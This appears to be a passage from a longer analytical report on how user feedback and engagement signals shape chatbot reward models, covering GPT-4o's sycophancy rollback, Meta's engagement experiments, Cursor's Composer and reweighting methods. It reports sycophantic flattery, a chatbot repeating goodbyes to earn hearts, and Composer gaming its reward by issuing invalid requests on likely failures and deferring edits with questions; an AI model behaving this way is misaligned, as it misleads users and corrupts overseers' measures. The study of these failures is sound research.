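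Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draw on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that before release, OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of ChatGPT down to a handful and compared these in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day after using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released HH.

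OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. They were a poor check on this update because a model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well in a test that counts them. An independent check would have measured something else, such as how often the model corrected users who were wrong.

Users began complaining almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

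It is unclear why the people in the A/B tests liked a model that others found absurd. The people who complained online may have been unusual, or flattery that is pleasant in a single answer may become tiresome after a few days. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports the second explanation. It attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

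### How much the thumbs explain

In its fuller statement of 2 May, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually, and called this an "early assessment". The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler conclusion by OpenAI's teams, who found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Users' approval is part of the cause in both accounts. OpenAI would have to retrain the same model without the thumbs reward and compare the two to find out how large a part it played, and neither account mentions such a test.

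OpenAI rolled back to a version from March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the company kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost recent gains in maths, science and coding.

A Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima suggests one reason the problem began before April. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to the model. If so, ordinary users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o on a large scale, regardless of any effect from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This is much stronger evidence than a privacy policy that permits such training, but it doesn't show how much weight the choices had or how many came from casual conversations.

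OpenAI also didn't break the effect down by type of use. The cereal cafe example suggests that the flattery reached business questions, where a bad answer can cost someone their savings, but it is one anecdote about a joke. Nobody has published figures on whether the April model gave nurses or lawyers worse answers than the March model did.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, take its expert testers' impressions more seriously, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help more with flattery that grows tiresome than with mistakes that users never discover. Experts interviewed by Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and considered sycophancy a problem for the whole industry.

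### OpenAI's later use of feedback

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later announced GPT-4o's final retirement and said that feedback from these subscribers, who liked the model's warmth and its help with creative ideas, had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

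By then, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, since people had to pay for access and select it from a submenu for each new chat. Still, a small and vocal group seems to have influenced the default models that everyone else used. This influence may have come from OpenAI's staff reading the complaints, rather than through a reward model. Staff may have responded by adding the new settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which let one person have a friendlier chatbot without imposing it on other users.

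Companies are under commercial pressure to give users' reactions more weight. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism takes this to mean increasing engagement, even if that makes the model more sycophantic. The phrase could also cover something more useful, such as checking responses that received a thumbs-down for factual errors.

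### Training Meta's AI characters

Meta has published far more detail than OpenAI, though about a product with a different purpose. Nie and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters with the explicit goal of increasing engagement, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. They measured the breadth of engagement (how regularly users engaged during a week) and its depth (how much the active users engaged). Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

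The researchers limited each character's share of the training data, removed near-duplicate prompts, and drew at least 10% of the sample from the first turns of conversations. They also controlled the mix of languages, regions, conversation lengths and purposes.

To find difficult prompts, the researchers picked those whose answers got the lowest average scores from the reward model. But long conversations got low scores regardless of difficulty, and role-play and romantic prompts ended up over-represented by a factor of four. The researchers then switched to prompts whose answers varied most in score. The developer of a general assistant could make the same mistake and fill a training set with companionship conversations, even if these were a tiny part of the assistant's use.

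### Four biases in users' reactions

To supplement the paid annotators' judgments, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict five kinds of user behaviour, including hearts, thumbs and written complaints. They kept two of these models, which predicted thumbs-up clicks and whether the user would continue the chat, and used them only to help choose good examples for the chatbot to imitate. They judged that four biases made the predictions too easy to exploit as a direct reward.

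Users often ignored clarifying questions and gave a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so the prediction model scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. A reward based on these clicks would discourage a chatbot from asking for a patient's weight before recommending a dose.

Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when both sides were saying thank you and good night. The model learned to score pleasantries highly, a result Nie and colleagues compare to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The models also gave too much weight to how happy the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest answer.

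The remaining bias is the most relevant to mixing casual and professional use. The ratio of approval to disapproval varied a lot with the purpose of the chat, for example between romantic role-play and making images. A model could therefore predict reactions well by recognising the purpose and ignoring the quality of the answer. Suppose two kinds of chat supply equal numbers of reactions, and 80% are positive for one kind and 40% for the other. A model that always predicts approval for the first kind and disapproval for the second will be right 70% of the time without any information about the quality of the answers.

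Such a model would be little help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, which usually share a purpose. An answer might also change the apparent purpose, for instance by turning a practical question into playful banter. If banter usually gets approval, that answer could score higher for the wrong reason. (Meta's researchers don't report this last effect. It is a guess about where the shortcut could lead.)

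### The failure of version 12

Version 12 is the clearest case of a reward score rising while user engagement got worse. On user traffic, a reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, which came from Meta's testers and contractors, the figure was 43.7%. When Meta tried version 12 on real users, breadth of engagement barely moved (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

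Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They describe the two percentages in the main text as results on two sets of conversations, but in a caption as results from reward models trained on two sets. Either way, the gap was a warning. Meta afterwards tried to keep these win rates below 65%, and the next three versions improved engagement again.

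The main reward models for version 12 learned from paid annotators' choices, including choices about answers in real users' conversations, so its failure isn't simply a case of bad user feedback. Nie and colleagues cite the failure as a reason not to use predicted user reactions as a direct reward, but they don't say how much those predictions contributed to it. Overfitting to a narrow set of conversations could happen even with excellent annotators.

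Some unwanted habits didn't come from the reward. Version 12 used far too many emojis. In a separate experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps, apparently because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Training on casual chats might therefore make a chatbot more casual even if professionals supplied every judgment.

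The reward models also quickly became less accurate on new data. One trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted annotators' choices with 72.5% accuracy on that month's batch, but only 57.2% on October's. Adding the October data to its training raised accuracy on the October batch to 72.1%. The annotators' instructions hardly changed between the two batches, but the chatbots writing the answers did. If accuracy can fall this much in a month within one product, a reward model trained on social chat seems unlikely to score a discharge letter well without relevant examples.

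### What social training did to maths and code

Nie and colleagues also ran standard tests on version 7, the last before the public launch. The table compares it with the Llama model they started from.

| Test | Llama baseline | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 86.0% | 66.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 39.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% |
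| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 80.5% | 77.4% |

The losses on the first two tests are large, even though the researchers mixed in some of Llama's own training data to protect its general abilities. They reflect a decision to train for social chat. The training relied on internal conversations and paid annotators, and Meta had by then tried only a few early versions on small groups of outside users, so we can't tell from these figures what public feedback does to a chatbot.

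The loss also doesn't seem to have grown with each round of training. Most scores were stable or improved between version 2 and version 7, with MBPP the main exception. This suggests that much of the loss came from the initial move to a new mix of training data, and less from repeated optimisation for engagement. The published test scores stop at version 7, so nobody outside Meta can tell whether accuracy fell further once millions of people were using the product.

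Real users' conversations helped Meta fix some errors. Its chatbot often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. Meta's researchers collected examples of this failure from live traffic and added preference pairs to correct the reward model's bias towards English. On a difficult set of test cases, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The researchers used people's messages to find the problem, but decided for themselves what a correct answer was.

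### Rewarding hearts

In a cleaner experiment on Meta's general assistant, Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions: zero, 0.1 or 0.3. They chose the heart partly because it was associated with retention. When a new user's rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up rate.

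They then assigned real users to the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

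Hearts increased by 9.7% and 28%. The true figure for the smaller increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 19%, but the larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Han and colleagues report a 4% or 16% loss of helpfulness. These percentages are hard to interpret, because only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.25 means the helpfulness model predicts that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time, if the averages are typical of individual pairs. With the lower weight on hearts, the figure is about 52%. The loss was therefore modest for any one answer, but it was an average over a whole set of prompts, while the gain was 280 extra hearts per million messages.

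Before the chatbot was trained to get hearts, hearts and helpfulness tended to go together, and people do leave hearts on factual answers they believe are correct. But in training, the chatbot learned easier ways to get them. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though they didn't get longer. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, and the version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

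The heart model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. They suggested that a later version use hearts only to choose among answers that already score well on helpfulness, so that a friendly tone couldn't make up for inaccuracy.

This is the only case here with results by type of use. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which had also received most of the hearts in the training data. The researchers didn't break down anything except hearts this way, so the overall loss in helpfulness could have come mainly from work questions, mainly from companionship, or equally from all uses.

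In a side experiment, Han and colleagues took an Anthropic dataset of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it as liked or disliked. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. The random choice made approval equally likely for every question, so the model couldn't gain anything by recognising the topic. Nie and colleagues found that real reactions lack this balance, so the loss of accuracy on real data could be considerably larger.

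### A chatbot tuned for voters

In 2025, Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena, the public voting site. After users raised questions, the site's organisers published more than 2,000 of the votes and said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than usual and often contained emoticons.

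The organisers then tested the version that Meta released to the public, and AiNews reports that it did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o. The released version may have been at least as accurate, since the votes measure only what visitors like. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* makes a similar point about how much such rankings depend on who votes. The episode shows that a company can tune a model's style to please a particular audience, but not that Meta trained this model on the site's votes or that the tuning made it worse at professional work.

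### A coding agent that learns from programmers

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, has trained on user reactions in a professional product, its coding agent Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates the agent from live use. (Daily Dose of Data Science dates this work to March 2026.) Cursor collects programmers' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model. After checking for regressions on its own tests, it can release a new version within about five hours.

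In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence of quality than a heart reaction, because the programmer has a reason to remove code that doesn't work. It isn't proof, since a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The company reports no margins of error for these figures and no separate test of accuracy before and after.

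Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It had to issue a formal request to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally threw out any example in which this request was invalid. The model learned to issue invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

The model later learned to put off risky edits by asking the programmer questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Without intervention, it would have edited less and less. Meta's thumbs model had the opposite fault, scoring clarifying questions too low. Having professional users therefore doesn't guarantee a sound reward, and how a company turns behaviour into a score can matter as much as who the users are. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users at least make such exploits easier to catch, since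 people trying to finish a job soon notice when the agent stops doing it.

Cursor's experience is the best evidence here that user reactions can make a professional tool better. It fits Don-Yehiya and colleagues' earlier finding that users' complaints help models fix errors they would otherwise miss. Programmers are a favourable case, though, because they can check an answer by running the code.

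### What the companies leave out

Companies report engagement as a percentage change and rarely give the starting level. Meta's tests of its characters lasted seven days, which is long enough to see whether people keep chatting but too short for most users to discover that they acted on bad advice. Much of what has been reported about OpenAI's internal handling of GPT-4o comes from anonymous employees, who may have wanted to defend their side of an argument within the company.

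The failures that became public were also mostly easy to see. Users laughed at ChatGPT's flattery, and Meta's staff could count the goodbyes. If the same training had made a chatbot slightly more likely to overlook a drug interaction, few users would have noticed, and A/B tests based on their reactions might well have shown an improvement. The lack of such reports is therefore weak evidence that professional answers were unharmed.

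Han and colleagues' three versions differed only in how much hearts counted, so Meta could have had nurses, lawyers and engineers grade each version's answers to the same questions from their work, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

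## Reweighting preference data towards professional use

A developer who thinks casual use has too much influence on a reward model can give comparisons from professional use more weight, without discarding any data. Pollsters have long weighted responses this way when a survey reached too many people of one kind. The same arithmetic works for preference data, and it reduces precision in the same way.

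### Post-stratification

*Kpop* (2021), a paper on survey weighting, gives an example in which women with degrees make up three-eighths of a sample but only a quarter of the population. A policy is supported by 80% of these women and 20% of everyone else. Support is therefore 42.5% in the sample, but true support in the population is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%, or 35%.

This correction is called post-stratification. The analyst divides the sample into groups, calculates an estimate for each group, and averages the estimates by population shares instead of sample shares. With preference data, the groups could be casual and professional conversations. In the earlier invented example, 70% of casual users but only 20% of professionals preferred the answer that agreed with the user, and it won with 54% overall. If the developer weights the two groups equally, that answer gets 45% and loses.

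A pollster can take the population shares from a census. A developer has to decide what share professionals ought to have.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

To train a reward model with the chosen shares, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training penalty by an importance weight:

weight = target share / observed share

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 200 are professional, and the developer wants professional use to count for half. The observed share is 2%, so each professional comparison gets a weight of 0.5/0.02, or 25. Each of the others gets 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. (Copying each professional comparison until there are 49 of it would have much the same effect. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) describes a method that copies data in this way to make a pool of raters resemble a target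 population.)

The weighted data still add up to 10,000, but they contain less information than 10,000 equally weighted comparisons. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the weights sum to 10,000, and their squares sum to 200 × 625 plus 9,800 × 0.26, or about 127,551. The effective sample size is therefore about 784. The table shows how this size depends on the target. Its last column gives the standard error of a result near 50%, assuming the comparisons are independent and equally noisy.

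| Target share for professional use | Weight of a professional comparison | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no reweighting) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 5 | 7,538 | 0.6 points |
| 32.2% (work's share of personal ChatGPT messages) | 16.1 | 1,769 | 1.2 points |
| 50% | 25 | 784 | 1.8 points |

Reweighting reduces the effective sample size much less when the group is more common. If professionals supplied 32% of the 10,000 comparisons, raising their share of the total weight to half would leave an effective sample size of about 8,700.

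Large weights also magnify mistakes. Suppose four professional raters each click at random on ten comparisons. Their 40 clicks are 0.4% of the data, but after weighting they carry 10% of the total weight, the same as 1,960 casual comparisons.

Statisticians often limit this damage by trimming the largest weights. If the developer caps the weight on professional use at 10 and raises the other weights to compensate, the effective sample size recovers to about 3,770, but professional use then makes up only 20% of the total weight. *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016) notes that analysts mostly choose such cutoffs ad hoc.

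The weight a comparison needs also depends on the rest of the dataset. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) stresses that survey weights are constructed from the whole survey. If a developer collects 300 more professional comparisons, the weight needed to reach one half falls from 25 to 10.3, so keeping the old weights will overshoot the target.

### Correcting for who leaves feedback

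Weights can also correct for feedback selection if the developer knows how often each kind of user reacts. If nurses react a third as often as everyone else, each nurse's reaction can count three times. But people's tendency to react may also depend on whether they liked the answer, and the developer doesn't know what the silent users thought.

Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Perhaps 500 users were satisfied and 10% of them clicked, while 20% of the 500 dissatisfied users did. Or perhaps 800 were satisfied and 6.25% of them clicked, while half of the 200 dissatisfied users did. Both explanations fit the clicks exactly, so collecting more clicks of the same kind can't settle which is right.

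Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, get around this by assuming that around 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are around 2.5 times as likely to do so, with wide margins on both figures. Their method first groups conversations by topic. It then estimates satisfaction within each topic, pulling the estimates for topics with few reactions towards the overall average. Finally, it averages the topics, weighting each by its share of all conversations rather than its share of the feedback.

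The researchers tested the method on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with four answers to each. An answer counted as satisfactory if GPT-4 had given it at least 7 out of 10, as it had for 62.5% of them. They hid these scores and simulated feedback in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to react.

| Method | Estimated satisfaction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the feedback | 26.2% | 36.3 points |
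| Reweighting by topic | 36.4% | 26.1 points |
| Reweighting by topic, with assumptions about reaction rates | 54.8% | 7.7 points |

Reweighting by topic alone wasn't enough, because dissatisfied users were over-represented within each topic too. The full method did much better but was still imprecise, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. In 50 repeats with new simulated feedback, the interval always contained the true figure, but it was typically about 40 points wide. When satisfied and dissatisfied users reacted equally often, the full method was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average was off by 2.5. A company whose users mostly leave positive feedback would need different assumptions.

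Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a real deployment in which raw feedback implied that 34% of answers were good, while the corrected figure was 83%. They call 83% the true quality, but it is an estimate from a 2025 publication that Morandi co-wrote. That publication's core method was apparently the same topic reweighting that missed by 26 points in the later test. The case shows how much a correction can change the result, but not that the corrected figure is right.

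This work estimates how satisfied users are but does not train a reward model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, using actions such as copying an answer. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a reply in an open-ended chat, however much they liked it. A developer who treated every uncopied answer as bad would therefore penalise casual chat, whereas hearts and thank-yous tend to favour it.

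Their method estimates the probability that the user liked each uncopied answer anyway, and counts the answer as partly good. On UltraFeedback, the reward model's scores explained 52% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 15% when the researchers treated uncopied answers as bad. The figure fell to 39% when they removed the method's estimate of how likely people were to act on each answer.

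These gains also come from simulated behaviour. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased only if it estimates those probabilities correctly, and Morandi and Viswanathan's argument suggests that feedback alone may not be enough to estimate them.

One problem Nie and colleagues found in Meta's data is that approval rates depend on the purpose of the chat. A developer could partly fix this in a simpler way, by weighting the clicks so that approval and disapproval count equally within each purpose. A reward model would then gain nothing just by recognising romantic role-play.

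### Methods that protect the worst-served group

Weights based on group size help small groups, but the smallest group isn't always the worst served. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the weights during training according to how well the model is doing for each group. The method is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, the GRPO in the earlier Reddit experiments, although they share initials. A group in the Reddit experiments' method is a set of answers to one prompt, rather than a set of people or a subject area as in Ramesh and colleagues' paper.

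The method adds the group's name to the prompt and trains the chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by exp(step size × loss), where the loss is the training penalty for that group, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose casual and professional comparisons start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the professional weight would reach 73% after 20 steps if the losses stayed the same. In practice, the professional loss should fall as that group's weight grows, which slows the shift.

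The researchers tested a version of this on Gemma-2B, a small open model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. Egypt and Japan appear to have started out worst. Japan had the most data of the five, so weights based only on the amount of data would have reduced its influence.

In simulations, the method also beat ordinary importance weights, most clearly when the groups differed in both preferences and size. Ramesh and colleagues found little advantage when groups were balanced and equally hard to learn, and they warn that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance.

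*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first uses two groups of simulated users with different preferences to show why a single reward model is inadequate. Its method sorts people into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains one chatbot to improve the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
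|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurred between an even split and two to one, and at ten to one the reward model did worse than chance on the minority's preferences. In the final test on the same groups, a chatbot trained with the ten-to-one reward model beat the original chatbot 55% of the time by the majority's preferences and 45% by the minority's. With MaxMin-RLHF, the figures were 57.5% and 60%, so the minority gained with no measurable loss to the majority. But GPT-4 both played the users and judged the results, and there were only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

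Separate reward models need enough data from each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the MaxMin experiments and found that the minority's results came close to the majority's only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. In the earlier example, the 200 professional comparisons make up 2% of the data.

Their alternative uses everyone's comparisons to learn which qualities matter, and each group's own comparisons only to learn how much weight that group gives each quality. It improved win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF. This approach would suit the paracetamol question, where the two askers differ mainly in how much detail they need.

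Under all these methods, disagreement among raters can look the same as neglect of their preferences. If physicians split evenly over borderline answers, no reward model can bring their average loss on those comparisons below 0.69, the loss from giving each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A method that adds weight where loss is highest could keep adding it to these comparisons, even though the reward model can learn nothing from them.

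Newer work defines protection in other ways. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares how well each group does with the best result that group could get, so a group that is hard to satisfy doesn't automatically look neglected. The paper also describes work by Latham and Moharrami (2026), who set a minimum benefit for protected groups and then maximise the benefit to the whole population. A developer could use such a minimum to protect nurses without letting their results determine every training step. *TPO* (2026) extends the worst-case approach to changes in each group's questions and preferences, as well as in the groups' shares.

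### Letting a target dataset set the weights

A developer can also weight each comparison individually, without sorting conversations into groups. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, started with 155,577 comparisons from Arena and a smaller, carefully judged set on science, maths and coding. They calculated how slightly increasing each Arena comparison's weight would change the reward model's loss on the smaller set, adjusted the weights accordingly, and repeated the process.

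On 6,796 new technical comparisons, the weighted model's loss was 0.578, about 15% lower than without weights. The best method that discarded unhelpful comparisons reached 0.619. These results are the most direct evidence that reweighting general votes can help with specialist questions. But the unweighted loss must have been about 0.68, barely better than a coin toss, so there was plenty of room to improve. The reward model had half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, although the researchers report that the weights carry over to much larger models.

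The method still needs expert judgments as a target. This experiment used 6,796 judgments from qualified people or automatic checks, not counting those for the final test. At $25 each, the rate assumed earlier for doctors, that many would cost about $170,000.

### Collecting the missing comparisons

Collecting new professional comparisons can help more than giving existing ones larger weights. If the developer in the main example collected 800 more, it would have 1,000 professional comparisons and 9,800 others. With the target still at one half, the effective sample size would rise from 784 to about 3,630. At $25 each, the new comparisons would cost $20,000.

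Ordinary comparisons are far cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-labelled pair for the Skywork reward models cost between $0.10 and $0.70. But they found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of their data brought almost no improvement.

Stratified sampling, which draws a planned number of conversations from each group, keeps small groups from being left out by chance. It can also direct expensive human reviewers to where they are most useful. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs when an AI judge has already scored every item. Assigning more human reviews to groups where the AI judge is unreliable saves up to 12.9% of the human review budget, though reaching that figure requires the judge's reliability to differ greatly between groups.

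Dividing the data into groups isn't enough by itself. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), allocating test questions by group size alone reduced the error to about 91% of that from simple random sampling. Also accounting for how much results varied within each group produced larger gains.

An adaptive design, which uses early labels to decide what to label next, can reduce the number of labels needed even further. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) reports that, on Arena votes, this design needed 37% to 48% fewer labels for equally precise estimates. All three sampling studies report reductions for measuring performance, and training a reward model might benefit from different comparisons.

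### What weights can't fix

Reweighting can't supply judgments that nobody gave. If no pharmacist has compared answers about drugs for dialysis patients, the observed share is zero, so the formula divides by zero. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar limit. Its bound on the error grows as the chatbot's prompts and answers move away from the reward model's training data, and doesn't apply at all where the two don't overlap.

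Weights can't correct lay people's errors on professional questions either. If the small-business owner overlooks the bad clause in the contract, a weight of 25 makes the mistake count 25 times. Only a better judge or an independent check would correct the mistake.

The method also depends on classifying conversations correctly, which is hard when professional use is rare. Suppose a classifier finds 180 of the 200 professional comparisons but also labels 196 of the 9,800 others (2%) as professional. Fewer than half of the comparisons in the labelled group are then professional. If the developer gives this group half the total weight, professional use will get only about 24% of the weight.

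More surprisingly, reweighting can have little lasting effect on large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks with weights as lopsided as 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios it was undetectable by the end. A network that can fit every example doesn't have to fit some worse to fit others better. Once it gets both the casual and the professional comparisons right, counting some of them 25 times hardly changes what it learns.

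Later work supports this explanation and clarifies when it applies. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the fading effect mathematically. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the failures occurred with losses that shrink exponentially as the model becomes more confident, and the Bradley-Terry loss is one of these.

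In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) give a small demonstration with images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had learned all four about equally well by step 70. Their simplified theoretical model eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights, so stopping early preserves the benefit of weighting. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also preserved part of the benefit.

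The problem may be less serious for reward models than for image classifiers. If a nurse and a curious person choose differently between the same two answers to the same question, no pair of scores can fit both choices, so the weights affect the scores however long training lasts. But most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so a large enough model could memorise conflicting votes on slightly different questions, and the effect of the weights would then fade.

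Driss and colleagues got a clear benefit from weights when they stopped training early. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports better summaries and chatbot answers after retraining reward models with importance weights, though those weights were meant to correct for changes in the chatbot's answers during training. So weights can work in reward models, but a developer has to check that they still have an effect at the end of training.

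### Who chooses the target

The developer normally chooses the target shares, and in doing so takes a side in the dispute over whose judgments should count. Matching the mix of messages on personal ChatGPT accounts would give work about a third of the influence. A target based on possible harm would give more influence to medical questions, whether from nurses or parents, but the developer would have to estimate how much harm bad answers do. *balance* (2023), which describes survey-weighting software, warns that detailed figures for the target population may be unavailable even in ordinary surveys.

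Methods without explicit target shares involve the same choice. Driss and colleagues' weights depend on who assembles the target dataset. In worst-group training, the developer decides what counts as a group. If all professionals form one group, programmers may dominate it and nurses may stay badly served. If nurses, lawyers and programmers have separate groups, any of these groups can gain weight when it is the worst served, but each has less data.

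A developer who is unsure what share of the preference data professional use should make up could train reward models with target shares of 10%, 32% and 50%, and test each on questions that qualified people have judged. If the results barely differ, the choice of target matters little for accuracy. Large differences would at least show the developer what each group gains or loses under each target.

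## Separating preference data by use, and replacing it

A reweighted reward model still applies one standard to everybody. A developer can avoid this by making the score depend on the situation, or by training separate models for separate uses. In some professional fields, the developer can also check answers against a written standard instead of asking which answer people like.

### Telling the reward model who is asking

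The mildest form of separation keeps one reward model and all the data, but adds a line of context to each prompt, such as "the user is a nurse on a hospital ward". Chatbots often receive this kind of information in a system prompt. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses system prompts that specify the user's background knowledge and the tone and depth of the answer.

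*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* tested whether reward models use such lines. GPT-4 Turbo wrote prompts, each with two possible contexts that reversed which answer was better. One prompt asked for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay would cover nutritional facts for a student in a nutrition class, but economics for a student entering a business competition. Without the context, a seven-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the context it was right 75% of the time, and after training on similar examples, 96%.

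Context determines which answer is better in these synthetic cases, but it seems to matter much less in real votes. On 1,000 votes from Arena, adding GPT-4's guess at the context raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%, though the guesses may have been poor. Some reward models also ignored context. When the prompt called for a nonsense answer and a random rating, one of them still matched Arena voters' choices 72% of the time.

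Later results are similar. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), information about a user's values or style raised accuracy by about 12%, but no reward model got past 75%, even though the full context was enough to determine the better answer in every pair. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that an AI judge's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.0% with a description of the user, and to 64.2% with the user's explicit style requirements. So a developer can't assume that the word "nurse" in a prompt will change a reward model's scores. The training data need comparisons in which that word changes which answer is better.

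### Several scores for each answer

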